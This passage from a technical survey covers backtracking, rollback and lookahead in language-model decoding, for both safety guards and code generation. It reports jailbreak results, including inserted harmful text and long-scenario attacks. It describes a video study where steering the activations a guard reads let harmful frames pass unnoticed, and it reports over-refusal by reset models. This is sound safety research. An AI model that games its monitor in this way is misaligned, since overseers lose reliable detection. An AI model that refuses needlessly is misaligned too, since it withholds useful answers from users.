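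If all N attempts fail, the program continues with the unsafe text. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing at that point instead. They used the same classifier to check text during generation and to evaluate the final answers, so the remaining 4.53% probably consists mainly of answers that ran out of attempts, and harmful answers that the classifier misses are not counted.

The later *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Alibaba team that also worked on CARE, partly addresses this objection by replacing the guard with one that labels each token as it arrives. With Qwen3-4B, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one separate judge and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. Quality rose from 50.0 to 66.4, perhaps because the judge scores a safe alternative higher than a harmful answer. The average wait was 70.1 tokens. When the model reasoned at length before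 answering, the wait grew to 101.0 tokens and the first judge rated only 72.0% of the answers safe, up from 43.8%.

### Deleting a chosen number of tokens

A reset is wasteful when the problem comes late, such as one offensive comment after pages of correct code. To avoid discarding the good text, *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trained a model to mark the harmful passage by repeating it and then write a replacement. Repeating the passage uses extra tokens, so *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) developed a shorter command. The model generates one token for the type of violation and another for a number X. The program deletes the X tokens before the command from the output, and the model continues writing. As with the reset token, the deleted text remains in the model's context.

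The training examples were made by taking good answers from the model itself and inserting a harmful passage at a plausible point in each. The exact length of the passage to delete is therefore known, and the rest of the original answer provides a natural continuation. For the first stage, 300,000 such examples were generated.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a second language model, the critic, decides the reward:

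| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and left it in | −1 |
| Deleted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted text that contained no violation | −0.5 |

A repaired answer gets the same reward as one that was safe from the start. The rewards also determine how sure the model should be before it deletes anything. Let q be the probability that the last passage was a violation, and suppose that the rest of the answer is safe and every repair succeeds. The expected reward is q − 0.5 × (1 − q) for deleting the passage and (1 − q) − q for keeping it. Deleting is therefore better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%, so the best policy under these rewards will delete some harmless text.

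Sel and colleagues trained two Gemma 2 models and three Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each took about 800 GPU hours. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the five models. The attack in the second column inserts harmful text partway through an answer that begins harmlessly.

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted mid-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
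| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Deletion examples only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Deletion examples, then reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Training on the examples alone was enough to defend against inserted text, which closely resembles those examples. Reinforcement learning helped instead with ordinary harmful requests, where the model has to notice its own violations. In a separate test, the attack success rate was 1% with the full method, 7% when the program blocked deletions in the middle of an answer, and 18% when it blocked all deletions. Most of the gain therefore comes from deleting text at runtime, although the training also made first drafts somewhat safer.

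Scores on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original models. Compared with the repeat-and-replace format, the new command saved an average of 72.6 tokens per correction, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. The method also works with a less accurate critic. The original critic agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on 100 test cases. When Sel and colleagues replaced it with one that was right 82% of the time, harmful requests still succeeded only 2 to 4% of the time.

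### Where the cut falls and why the second attempt differs

| | Reset token | CARE | Chosen number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the failure | the model itself | a guard model | the model itself |
| How much the program deletes | the whole answer so far | the last b tokens | the last X tokens |
| Does the model still see the draft? | yes | no, only its own criticism of it | yes |
| What steers the second attempt | training to follow a reset with a safe answer | the self-criticism | training to continue safely |
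| Requirement | two stages of extra training | a guard running alongside | about 800 GPU hours of training |

A model that detects its own failures doesn't need a guard running during generation, but an attack that confuses the model may also stop it from detecting them. Attacks that disguised the request in a long invented scenario were the most effective against the reset models, perhaps because those prompts looked least like the training data. A guard is a separate model that an attack must also fool, and a developer can replace it without retraining the language model. However, CARE's original guard took a lot of compute to run, with 13 billion parameters compared with the language model's 7 billion.

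Where the text is cut also affects the second attempt, because a harmful sentence often follows from an earlier one that a short cut leaves in place. *RBCBF* addresses this by treating a violation as the result of risk that builds up over the text and using that build-up to decide where to cut. *C-SafeGen* cuts at the boundaries of claims, which it finds by checking when the model is likely to write a full stop or a line break. It deletes only the rejected claim and samples another. If the model gets stuck, *C-SafeGen* adds noise to the model's internal state or randomly masks parts of it so that the next attempt differs.

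A second attempt can also pass the guard's check and still be unsafe. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* describes a clear case of this with a program that regenerated parts of a video whenever a guard raised an alarm.

In this 2026 study, the guard's alarm cleared after 88.3% of 359 interventions, but the average number of harmful frames fell by only about 12%, from 46.25 to 40.74. The program had steered the video model by changing the same internal activations that the guard reads, so the new frames passed the guard while the harmful content remained. This failure is less likely with CARE because its self-criticism does not act directly on what the guard reads, but the result is still a good reason to use a different judge for the final score.

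### False alarms

The reset models often reset needlessly on harmful prompts. Llama reset on about half of them, although the same model trained without resets gave an unsafe answer to only 5.2%. In one published example, the model refuses to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and refuses again. The training pairs may be part of the reason, since none of them marks a safe answer as better than one that resets needlessly and then gives another safe answer.

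Alarms on ordinary questions matter more, because most questions are ordinary. If 1% of a service's answers are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones out of 10,000, so about 69% of its alarms will be false. Repeated checks produce more false alarms. CARE checks a 400-token answer 20 times, and if each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, nearly 10% of harmless answers would trigger at least one. The errors of successive checks overlap, so the actual figure would be lower.

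Like RAIN's judge, the guard has to rate unfinished text, a limitation that *FreoStream* (2026) emphasizes. To address this in training, the Qwen3Guard team had several models continue each prefix. They counted a prefix as unsafe only if at least 85% of the finished texts were unsafe and a large model, reading the prefix alone, also judged it unsafe. The guard thus learns from these continuations without having to generate any at runtime. It raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row.

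A false alarm does less harm here than in a filter that blocks the answer, because the user still gets a reply. But the second attempt tends to be more cautious, because CARE prompts the model with a warning that it may have written something inappropriate, even when it has not. In one of CARE's published examples, a user asks how people fake car accidents to extort money. Without intervention, the model lists the common tricks and advises the user to call the police. CARE interrupts the list, and the model gives general safety tips instead, which are less useful to someone who wants to recognize the fraud.

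### What the user sees

CARE deletes only text that is still in the buffer, so readers never see text disappear, but it cannot delete anything older. With 40 tokens in the buffer and a check every 20, a harmful passage is certain to still be hidden only if the guard recognizes it within about 20 tokens of its start. In the Qwen3Guard team's tests on ordinary answers, their guard's first alarm fell in the first sentence that human annotators had marked unsafe 86.0% of the time. For answers that included long reasoning, the guard caught only 66.8% of the unsafe content within 128 tokens, by which time the start of the passage would have left a 40-token buffer.

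The buffer also delays every answer. At the speed implied by the figures from Sel and colleagues, 40 tokens take about one and a half to two seconds. *SentGuard* (2026) buffers whole sentences instead of a fixed number of tokens. The guard checks one sentence while the model writes the next, and the interface shows only the sentences that have passed.

The other two methods can delete text of any length, so no fixed buffer is always long enough. Zhang and colleagues' program looks for the reset token once the generation is complete and then returns the remaining text. A chatbot that shows words as they arrive would have to hold back the entire answer or delete text already on the screen, which does not help much if the user has already copied harmful instructions from it. Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer, which hides a deletion only if X is smaller than the buffer.

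CARE's corrections are also visible to the user, because the self-criticism fills the new buffer and becomes part of the answer. When someone asked how to make a walkway slippery, the reply broke off in the middle of its first suggestion, apologized for its "previous response", most of which the user had never seen, and then explained how to make a walkway safer.

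## Lookahead and backtracking in code generation

CARE's guard estimates whether an unfinished answer is turning harmful, and some of its alarms are false. But a code checker can sometimes show with certainty that a partial program contains an error no later text can repair, so a search can drop that prefix without losing a good program.

### What a checker can prove about unfinished code

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the programming language Rust, which, roughly, forbids changing data while another part of the program still needs an existing view of it. In the example, a model stores a view of the start of a message under the name "tag", deletes the start of the message, and then writes "let prio = tag". This prefix can still become a valid program, because "tag" could be the beginning of a longer name, such as a function defined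 further down. If the next character is a full stop, the name is complete and the program must use the old view, so no continuation will compile.

A prefix checker decides whether some continuation could turn the text so far into a valid program. It is complete if it never rejects a prefix that could still succeed, and sound if it never accepts a dead end. An incomplete checker can make the search miss valid programs, while an unsound one only wastes time on dead ends.

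Grammar is the easiest thing to check, because a parser can follow the code as the model writes it and list the symbols that may come next. But only about 6% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript are pure syntax errors. The rest break type rules, for example by using a string as a number. Type checkers expect whole programs, and tests usually need them too. The part of the Rust compiler that would need rewriting to handle partial programs has more than 600,000 lines.

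Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues close the open brackets of a partial program, fill the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and run the ordinary compiler on the result. The model then receives any error message and revises its code. For a simplified version of Rust, they proved that the method never rejects a prefix that could still succeed. In tests with seven models, most combinations of model and task had fewer compilation errors and more correct programs with this method than with compiling only finished files.

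The more common approach is constrained decoding, or masking, which sets the probability of each token the checker rejects to zero at every step and rescales the others. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reported that masking by type rules more than halved compilation errors in TypeScript and consistently produced more correct programs.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same method on the same six models, with ten runs per setting, but found that masking reduced correctness. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems with tests, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% without masking and 72.3% with it at the lowest randomness setting. The incomplete type checker did not support calls to functions defined later in the program, so a model that began such a call had to continue with something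 improbable and often ran out of time or tokens. In a separate experiment with a complete syntax checker, masking helped, by 2.5% for a 32B model and by up to 54% for a 2B model.

### Masking and the wrong function (AdapTrack)

Masking can also go wrong when the checker is always right. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a request to compute the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The old function, matrix_rank, no longer exists in that version, and its replacement is linalg.matrix_rank.

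| Function | Probability without masking | Valid in PyTorch 2.0? | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | 57.44% | no | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | 19.21% | yes | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | 0.20% | yes | 57.70% |

The model gives the first token "matrix" a probability of 60.46%. The checker correctly allows it, because other valid functions, such as matrix_power, begin the same way. After "matrix_", the model puts 99.59% of its probability on "rank", which the checker now rejects. Masking rescales the remaining 0.41% to 100%, and the most probable token left is "power". The program therefore calls matrix_power, which multiplies a matrix by itself instead of computing its rank.

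Masking gives all the rejected probability to functions that share the opening "matrix_", but it should go to all valid functions in proportion to their original probabilities. With proportional sharing, linalg.matrix_rank would have a probability of at least 19.21 / (100 − 57.44), or 45%.

AdapTrack corrects this by going back:

1. The checker marks which tokens are invalid after the current prefix.
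2. For every earlier prefix, the program recalculates how much of the model's probability can still lead to valid text. Branches that it has not checked count as fully valid.
3. The program keeps each earlier token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one. If it drops a token, it draws a different one at that point and continues from there.

In the example, the probability of "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55%. The program therefore has a 0.55 / 60.46 chance, or about 0.9%, of keeping the token. Otherwise it deletes "matrix_" and starts again, which gives it a good chance of reaching linalg.matrix_rank. When little probability is lost, the program usually continues without backtracking. Li and colleagues prove that this preserves the model's relative probabilities among the valid texts the program has explored. The next section examines this kind of guarantee.

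The main test used 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. In the second version, these functions survive only under longer names that begin with "compat.v1". The prompt did not reveal the version, so only the checker had that information. The table gives the share of correct completions for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B:

| Task | No checker | Masking | AdapTrack |
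|---|---|---|---|
| Old functions, version 1 | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| Old functions, version 2 | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Old functions in 1,000 real files from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval in TypeScript | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP (simple programming tasks) in TypeScript | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The gains are largest in the second row because the task was designed to trigger the fault. On HumanEval, backtracking solves only eight more of the 159 problems than masking does. Backtracking also cannot make up for an incomplete checker. On MBPP, two of the four models did better with no checker than with AdapTrack, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the TypeScript checker.

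AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking in the version 1 test and about 60% more often in the version 2 test. It rarely had to go back far. On the library tasks, limiting backtracking to between two and eight tokens gave nearly the full benefit.

### Discarding only the failed part

A grammar also tells a program where the parts of a text begin and end, so the program can delete one part and keep the rest. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) uses this to generate SQL database queries. Whenever the model writes a column or table name, the program pauses and looks it up in the database's description. If the name does not exist, the program deletes only that name and has the model write another. To discourage repetition, it multiplies the probability of a deleted token by 0.3 for each time that token has been deleted.

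Nine small models averaged 28.9% correct queries with ordinary decoding, 35.2% with a grammar alone and 41.6% with IterGen. The strongest model improved only from 62.6% with the grammar to 63.7% with IterGen, probably because it seldom invented names. Llama 3 8B took 1.18 seconds per query with IterGen instead of 1.04.

The same idea works for tool calls, which a language model uses to operate other software. A tool call consists of a function name and a list of arguments. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a program checks each argument as soon as the model has written it. If the model writes a word where the function needs a number, the program deletes that argument but keeps the function name and the earlier arguments.

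When the call is complete, a logic solver checks it against rules about the order of actions, for example that a shop assistant must identify a customer before opening an order. If the call breaks a rule, the program discards the whole call without running it. Deleting single arguments requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose, so with models such as GPT-5 the program has to request the whole call again.

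### Looking ahead only where the model is uncertain (AdaDec)

Syntax and type checkers miss programs that compile but give wrong results. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 46 HumanEval problems that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B got wrong and marked where each program first departed from the logic of a correct solution. In 87% of cases this was at the start of a line, where the model might write "return" when it needed a "for" loop. The right token was often the model's second or third choice.

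The model was also unusually uncertain at these points. He and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.1 when three tokens are equally likely. The median was 1.26 where the programs went wrong and 0.03 everywhere else.

AdaDec uses this as a trigger:

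1. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, the program decodes as usual.
2. If it is above the threshold, the program takes the three most probable tokens and extends each by five more tokens with greedy decoding.
3. The program averages the logarithms of the probabilities along each extension, including the candidate token, and commits the candidate with the highest average. It discards the simulated text.

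Suppose that "return" has a probability of 0.5 and "for" has 0.3, and that each of the next five tokens has a probability of 0.6 after "return" and 0.9 after "for". The average log probability over all six tokens is −0.54 for "return" and −0.29 for "for", so the program writes "for".

The threshold ranges from about 0.6 to 1.3, depending on the model. To set it, the program runs the model on correct solutions from another benchmark and records when the model's most likely next token matches the solution. A simple statistical model then finds the entropy that best separates matches from misses. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, models solved an average of 1.8 percentage points more problems with these thresholds than with a fixed threshold of 1.2.

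AdaDec has no exact checker. Its score is almost the one that NeuroLogic A*esque uses when there are no required words, and it never returns to an earlier prefix. He and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding and with a beam search that keeps three prefixes, on nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The gains are in percentage points of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Gain, beam search | Gain, AdaDec | Extra time, beam search | Extra time, AdaDec |
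|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164 problems) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 115% | 12% |
| MBPP+ (378 problems) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 73% | 11% |
| DevEval (238 tasks from real projects) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 120% | 37% |

AdaDec slows generation only slightly, partly because it pauses at just 6.75% of tokens or so. It simulates 15 tokens per pause, which is about one for each token it writes, so a larger slowdown would not be surprising. The slowdown is also small because greedy decoding sometimes fell into long repetitive loops, which AdaDec avoided.

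Those loops may also explain some of the accuracy gains. On MBPP+, AdaDec gained an average of 13.7 points with the four Qwen3 models but only 2.7 with the five models specialized in code. With greedy decoding, Qwen3 8B solved 29.4% of these problems, fewer than the smaller Qwen3 4B (40.5%), which suggests that something other than poor logic caused some of its failures.

With DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on HumanEval+, accuracy peaked at five tokens of lookahead and was slightly lower with up to nine. The difference is at most three problems, so it is weak evidence about which length is best.

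Uncertainty can trigger deletion instead of lookahead. Molnár and Tajti (2026), in *Local Backtracking Mechanisms in Generative Modelling*, trained a small controller that uses signals such as the model's confidence to decide how many recent tokens to delete. The controller raised the share of HumanEval problems a 7B model solved from 13.4% to 15.8% and slowed generation by about 15%. They present it as an alternative to beam search and Tree of Thoughts that needs less computation because it keeps only one draft at a time.

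### Different searches with the same checks (TreeCoder)

These studies use different models, checkers and tasks, so their results do not show which search is best. Princis, Sharma and David (2026), in *TreeCoder*, built a framework that runs several searches with the same checks. Each method repeats four operations on a tree of partial programs: it expands some nodes, updates their scores, prunes the tree and chooses where to continue. They classify the methods as follows:

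| Method | Drafts at a time | Returns to earlier prefixes? | Simulates to the end? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | several | no | no | text in proportion to its probability |
| Beam search | several | no | no | most probable text |
| Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) | several | no | no | text in proportion to its probability |
| Best-first search | one | yes | no | most probable text |
| MCTS | one | yes | yes | most probable text |
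| ASAp | one | yes | yes | text in proportion to its probability |

When a draft fails a check, SMC replaces it with a copy of a surviving draft. ASAp writes complete programs one after another and lowers the probability of openings that led to failures.

In the first comparison, CodeLlama 7B wrote Python solutions to MBPP problems under three checks: valid syntax, no comments, and passing the example tests in the prompt. The second comparison set a soft limit of ten seconds per problem. Each method could use the combination of checks and settings that the framework had chosen as best for it on 50 other problems.

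| Method | Solved, no time limit | Seconds per problem | Solved, ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.7% | 3.2 | 55.7% |
| SMC | 61.4% | 5.5 | 59.2% |
| Beam search | 63.0% | 16.1 | 57.8% |
| MCTS | 65.3% | 78.4 | 50.4% |
| ASAp | 68.9% | 84.1 | 49.9% |

The time limit nearly reverses the ranking. MCTS and ASAp do best when they can run for more than a minute, but under the limit they barely beat a single unchecked sample, which solved 49.6%. In the first comparison, MCTS used about 3.5 times as many model evaluations as sampling but took 24 times as long, because it simulates one program at a time while sampling extends five in parallel. With the larger CodeLlama 13B and a ten-second limit, SMC solved 67.1% and MCTS 25.5%.

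The checks mattered more than the choice of search method. With sampling, CodeLlama 7B solved 32.3% of the problems with no checks, 34.0% with a syntax check and 60.0% with the example tests. Changing the search method then added at most about eight points. The final score uses both the example tests and hidden tests, so part of the gain comes from checking answers against some of the tests used for scoring.

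The example tests run only on finished programs, so most of this gain does not come from rejecting prefixes. A much simpler procedure that writes complete programs until one passes all the checks or it has made five attempts solved 57.6% in 5.7 seconds. Sampling inside the framework did slightly better, with 60.7% in 3.2 seconds, because it drops programs with broken syntax early and writes several at once.

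The Python comparison did not include best-first search, which Princis and colleagues tested on Rust. This search follows the most probable continuation. If the Rust checker rejects it, the search returns to the start of the last line, lowers the scores along the rejected path and tries the best remaining branch. Each check takes about a second, so the search checks only the continuation it has chosen. The share of programs that compiled rose from 63.8% to 88.3%, and the time per problem rose from 4.7 to 21.4 seconds. Princis and colleagues do not report how many of the Rust programs were also correct.

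## Backtracking as accurate sampling (VGB)

Most of the searches so far look for one good text. AdapTrack also tries to keep the model's relative probabilities among the valid programs.

This matters when people want many outputs. A developer who has a model write 1,000 test cases for a function wants long lists and short ones, numbers and strings, in roughly the mix the model would produce if it made no mistakes. A search that always returns the highest-scoring text would return the same test case 1,000 times.

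### The target distribution

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, write this goal as

π*(y) ∝ π(y) × τ(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the complete text y after some prompt, and τ(y) is a weight that depends on how good the text is. The ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to one. If τ is 1 for valid texts and 0 for all others, π* is the model's distribution restricted to valid texts.

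For graded rewards, the usual weight is τ = exp(r / β), where r is the reward and β is a constant. With β = 0.5, a text with reward 1 counts 7.4 times as much as an equally probable text with reward 0. With β = 0.1, it counts about 22,000 times as much, so sampling with a very small β is nearly the same as searching for the text with the highest reward. Standard RLHF trains a model towards the same distribution, because it maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

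When τ is 0 or 1, a program can sample from π* exactly by generating complete texts until one is valid. This method, called rejection sampling, can be very slow. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e" and succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts, so rejection sampling would need about 1,700 attempts per valid text.

### Choosing each token by its value

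Checking text as it is generated can take far fewer tokens than checking only finished text. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, give the example of a model that writes random bits when only the string of all zeros is valid. For 20 bits, rejection sampling needs about 21 million tokens on average, while checking each prefix and redrawing any rejected bit needs an average of 40.

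But such a check gives the wrong proportions. Suppose the model writes three random bits, at least one of which must be 0. Seven strings are valid, so each should have probability 1/7 (14.3%). The checker accepts any bit unless the model has already written 11, in which case it accepts only 0. The string 110 therefore gets 25%, and the other six get 12.5% each. Masking shifted probability to matrix_power in the same way.

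To get the proportions right, the program needs the value of each prefix:

V(prefix) = average of τ over the complete texts that the model would write from this prefix

With exact values, the program can sample from π* one token at a time:

p(token | prefix) ∝ π(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

In the three-bit example, the value is 3/4 after a first bit of 1 and 1 after a first bit of 0, so the program writes 1 with probability 3/7. It then writes a second 1 with probability 1/3, because the value of 11 is 1/2 and the value of 10 is 1. The string 110 therefore has the correct probability, 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. GeLaTo uses the same formula and computes the values with a hidden Markov model.

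For most tasks nobody can calculate V, so developers usually have the model write many complete texts, record τ for each, and train a network to predict τ from the prefixes. The network's predictions always have some error.

### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues use a simple example to show what happens then. The model writes a, b or c at random, each with probability 1/3, and a text is valid if it contains no c. Valid texts should have a and b in equal proportions. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high when the last letter is a and exact otherwise. The program then chooses a with probability 1.1 / 2.1, or 52.4%.

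In a text of 100 letters, this gives about 52 a's on average instead of 50. Chance alone moves the count by about five, so the bias is hard to see. A text of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, and chance moves the count by only about 50. Someone guessing from a single text whether it came from the biased process or the correct one could be right about 59% of the time at 100 letters and 99% of the time at 10,000.

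Delayed value estimates cause a different failure. In another example, the correct distribution contains about 73% ones, but the estimated value of a prefix ignores its last bit. Both possible next bits then get the same estimate, so the program writes ones only 50% of the time. The estimate reflects each bit one position later, when step-by-step sampling can no longer change that bit but a program that can backtrack still could.

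### Going back a fixed number of tokens

Botta and colleagues tested a simple form of backtracking. The model generates text normally, and a scorer checks the text after every token. If the text fails the check, their program deletes the last B tokens, regenerates them with greedy decoding, and continues. It does this at most Q times per text. The aim is to produce a valid text, which they note is easier than sampling from π*.

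The experiment used a small model trained on strings of 32 balanced brackets, mostly round ones, and tested it on beginnings with many square ones. The scorer was a single layer that took the model's internal state as input and was trained on 792 strings. On beginnings where the model had already made mistakes, it completed 33.1% correctly without backtracking and 92.1% with four corrections of six tokens each. On 10,000 new beginnings, four corrections of four tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179 with top-p sampling and from 462 to 200 with unrestricted sampling.

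Greedy rewriting mattered a lot. When the program sampled the replacement tokens instead, it made 246 errors with top-p sampling, no better than without backtracking.

The more realistic test used CodeLlama 7B, which had to write 800 test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The score is the share of the 800 that were both correct and different from each other:

| Method | Distinct correct tests | Tokens generated |
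|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.3% | 38,400 |
| Best ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% | 122,933 |
| Backtracking, random scorer | 66.3% | not reported |
| Backtracking, trained scorer | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Backtracking, error-free scorer | 71.9% | not reported |

Backtracking used only about 3% more tokens than ordinary sampling. The 5.4-point lead is a little more than one standard error, so it is weak evidence by itself. The lead was clearer, at 71.0% against 60.6%, when the function had a misleading name such as "add". The trained scorer did almost as well as one that never made mistakes, so a better scorer would not have helped much here. Choosing among eight candidates did worse than choosing among two, probably because picking the highest-scoring line each time makes the tests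 more alike.

A developer must tune several settings for this method, including Q, B and the score below which the program goes back. The greedy rewriting also changes how often different outputs appear. Rohatgi and colleagues criticize the settings as ad hoc and propose a rule that uses the values themselves to set the probability of going back.

### A random walk with steps back

Their method is VGB, short for Value-Guided Sampling with Stochastic Backtracking. "Stochastic" means that chance decides when to go back. For a text of H tokens, the practical version works as follows:

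1. Start with an empty text.
2. Give the option of deleting the last token a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix. (An empty text has nothing to delete.)
3. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its probability times the estimated value of the prefix that includes it.
4. Draw one of these options at random, in proportion to the weights, and carry it out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the text has H tokens.

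The only change from step-by-step sampling is step 2. In the example with a, b and c, the weights in the middle of a text are as follows, divided by the true value of the current prefix:

| Last letter | Delete it | Add a | Add b | Add c | Chance of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | 51.2% |
| b | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | 48.8% |

The program still adds a too often, but it also deletes a more often than b. The same overestimate works in both directions.

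VGB can be viewed as a random walk on a tree whose points are prefixes, with a link from each prefix to every prefix one token longer. Each link's weight is the model's probability of the longer prefix times that prefix's estimated value. At each point, VGB chooses among the links, including the one back to the parent, in proportion to their weights. Such a walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete text has only one link, to its parent. If the program knows τ exactly for complete texts, this link has weight π(y) × τ(y), so in the long run complete texts appear in exactly the proportions of π*, even if the estimated values of unfinished texts are wrong.

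Rohatgi and colleagues took the idea for VGB from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for a problem in theoretical computer science. Given a rough count of the solutions to a puzzle, the walk draws solutions at random with almost equal probabilities, despite the errors in the count. The count of solutions that begin in a certain way corresponds to VGB's value function.

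### Why it is slow

Exact values do not make VGB fast. The exact value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations, weighted by their probabilities, so the weights for going forward add up to the weight for going back. A step back is therefore as likely as a step forward, and the length of the text follows a fair random walk that cannot go below zero.

Such a walk takes H² steps on average to first reach length H. That is 100 steps for 10 tokens and a million for 1,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 steps for ordinary decoding. Each step also needs estimated values for the possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the program uses only 32 candidates drawn from the model.

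VGB also has no final text until it finishes, because it can delete any token, including the first. A chatbot that used it could not show words as it generates them.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers a slightly different version of VGB. This version runs for a set number of steps and, at each step, leaves the text unchanged with probability 1/2, which prevents the text's length from alternating forever between even and odd. If the text is still incomplete after the last step, VGB starts again.

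The theorem makes two assumptions. The program must know τ exactly for complete texts, for example because it can run a test. For every unfinished text, the estimated value must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. Then a number of steps proportional to H² × (1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to bring the distribution of the complete texts as close to π* as the user wants. With values that are wrong by up to a factor of two, ε is 1 and the bound grows 16-fold. The errors cost time, but they do not bias the result. (Because most runs end on an incomplete text, the total is closer to H³, though a known modification brings it back to about H².)

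The second assumption is demanding because it applies to every prefix. A scorer violates it by giving zero to even one prefix that could still succeed, or a positive value to even one dead end. The next section covers measurements of how unreliable trained scorers for mathematical steps are.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee for scorers that are accurate only on average, without exact knowledge of τ. It says that VGB rarely neglects a text that should be common. For texts that make up all but a share δ of π*, VGB's probability is lower than the correct one by a factor of at most

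48 × H × (1 + ε)² / δ

Even when ε is near zero, this factor is 48,000 for H = 100 and δ = 0.1, and the number of steps grows with H⁵, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

The average in this assumption is over texts from π*, but developers train scorers on texts from the original model. If good texts are rare, the training data may include almost none of them. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which a scorer is almost perfect on average over the model's own texts but contains too little information for any program to sample well.

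### Tests on small artificial tasks

The first experiments used tasks small enough to compare the output with π* directly. For the example with a, b and c, a network learned the values from up to 10,000 random texts. VGB's output was closer to π* than that of step-by-step sampling, and the gap widened as the texts grew from 5 to 10 letters. The number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length when there were many training texts, in line with the theory, but considerably faster when there were few.

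In another task, each block of bits ended with a bit that recorded whether the number of ones before it was odd or even, and a text was valid only if that number was even in every block. Neural networks are slow to learn to tell odd from even but can easily read the last bit, so a partly trained scorer detected a bad block only after it was complete. Step-by-step sampling therefore has to guess, and it gets all of ten blocks right only about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB could delete the bad block, and it found valid texts in less time, with an advantage that grew with text length. This is the only experiment in which VGB had a shorter running time.

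### Tests on brackets

The bracket experiment used a setup similar to Botta and colleagues', with the roles of the two bracket types swapped. The model had to complete a string of round brackets after training on data that contained mostly square ones. Each method generated 3,000 completions of 17 tokens. In this test, the methods could not check the finished string.

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct strings | Steps per string |
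|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32, eight tokens at a time | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Choosing the best of eight tokens at each step gave the most correct strings but only 18 different ones, and VGB combined high accuracy with the most variety. The walk took 393 steps on average, somewhat more than the 17² = 289 that exact values would give. Adding momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction.

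VGB takes many steps to produce a correct string. A program that could check finished strings would need only about 17 / 0.58 = 29 steps per correct string if it repeated step-by-step sampling. The advantage of VGB is meant to be that its correct strings appear in closer to the model's own proportions. In a second test on 12 beginnings, this time with a check of the finished strings, Rohatgi and colleagues compared where the opening brackets fell with where they fall in correct strings from the model itself. VGB's error was lower than that of step-by-step sampling on all 12 beginnings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The version with momentum was no better than step-by-step sampling.

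Plain rejection sampling would have had no error, but it took about 604 steps per correct string on average, compared with about 416 for VGB. On two of the 12 beginnings, it took fewer steps than VGB. With 17 tokens, VGB saved about a third of the steps on average but gave up some accuracy. Its advantage should grow with length, because the number of steps rejection sampling needs can rise exponentially, but this experiment does not test that.

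### Tests on Python and on the letter "e"

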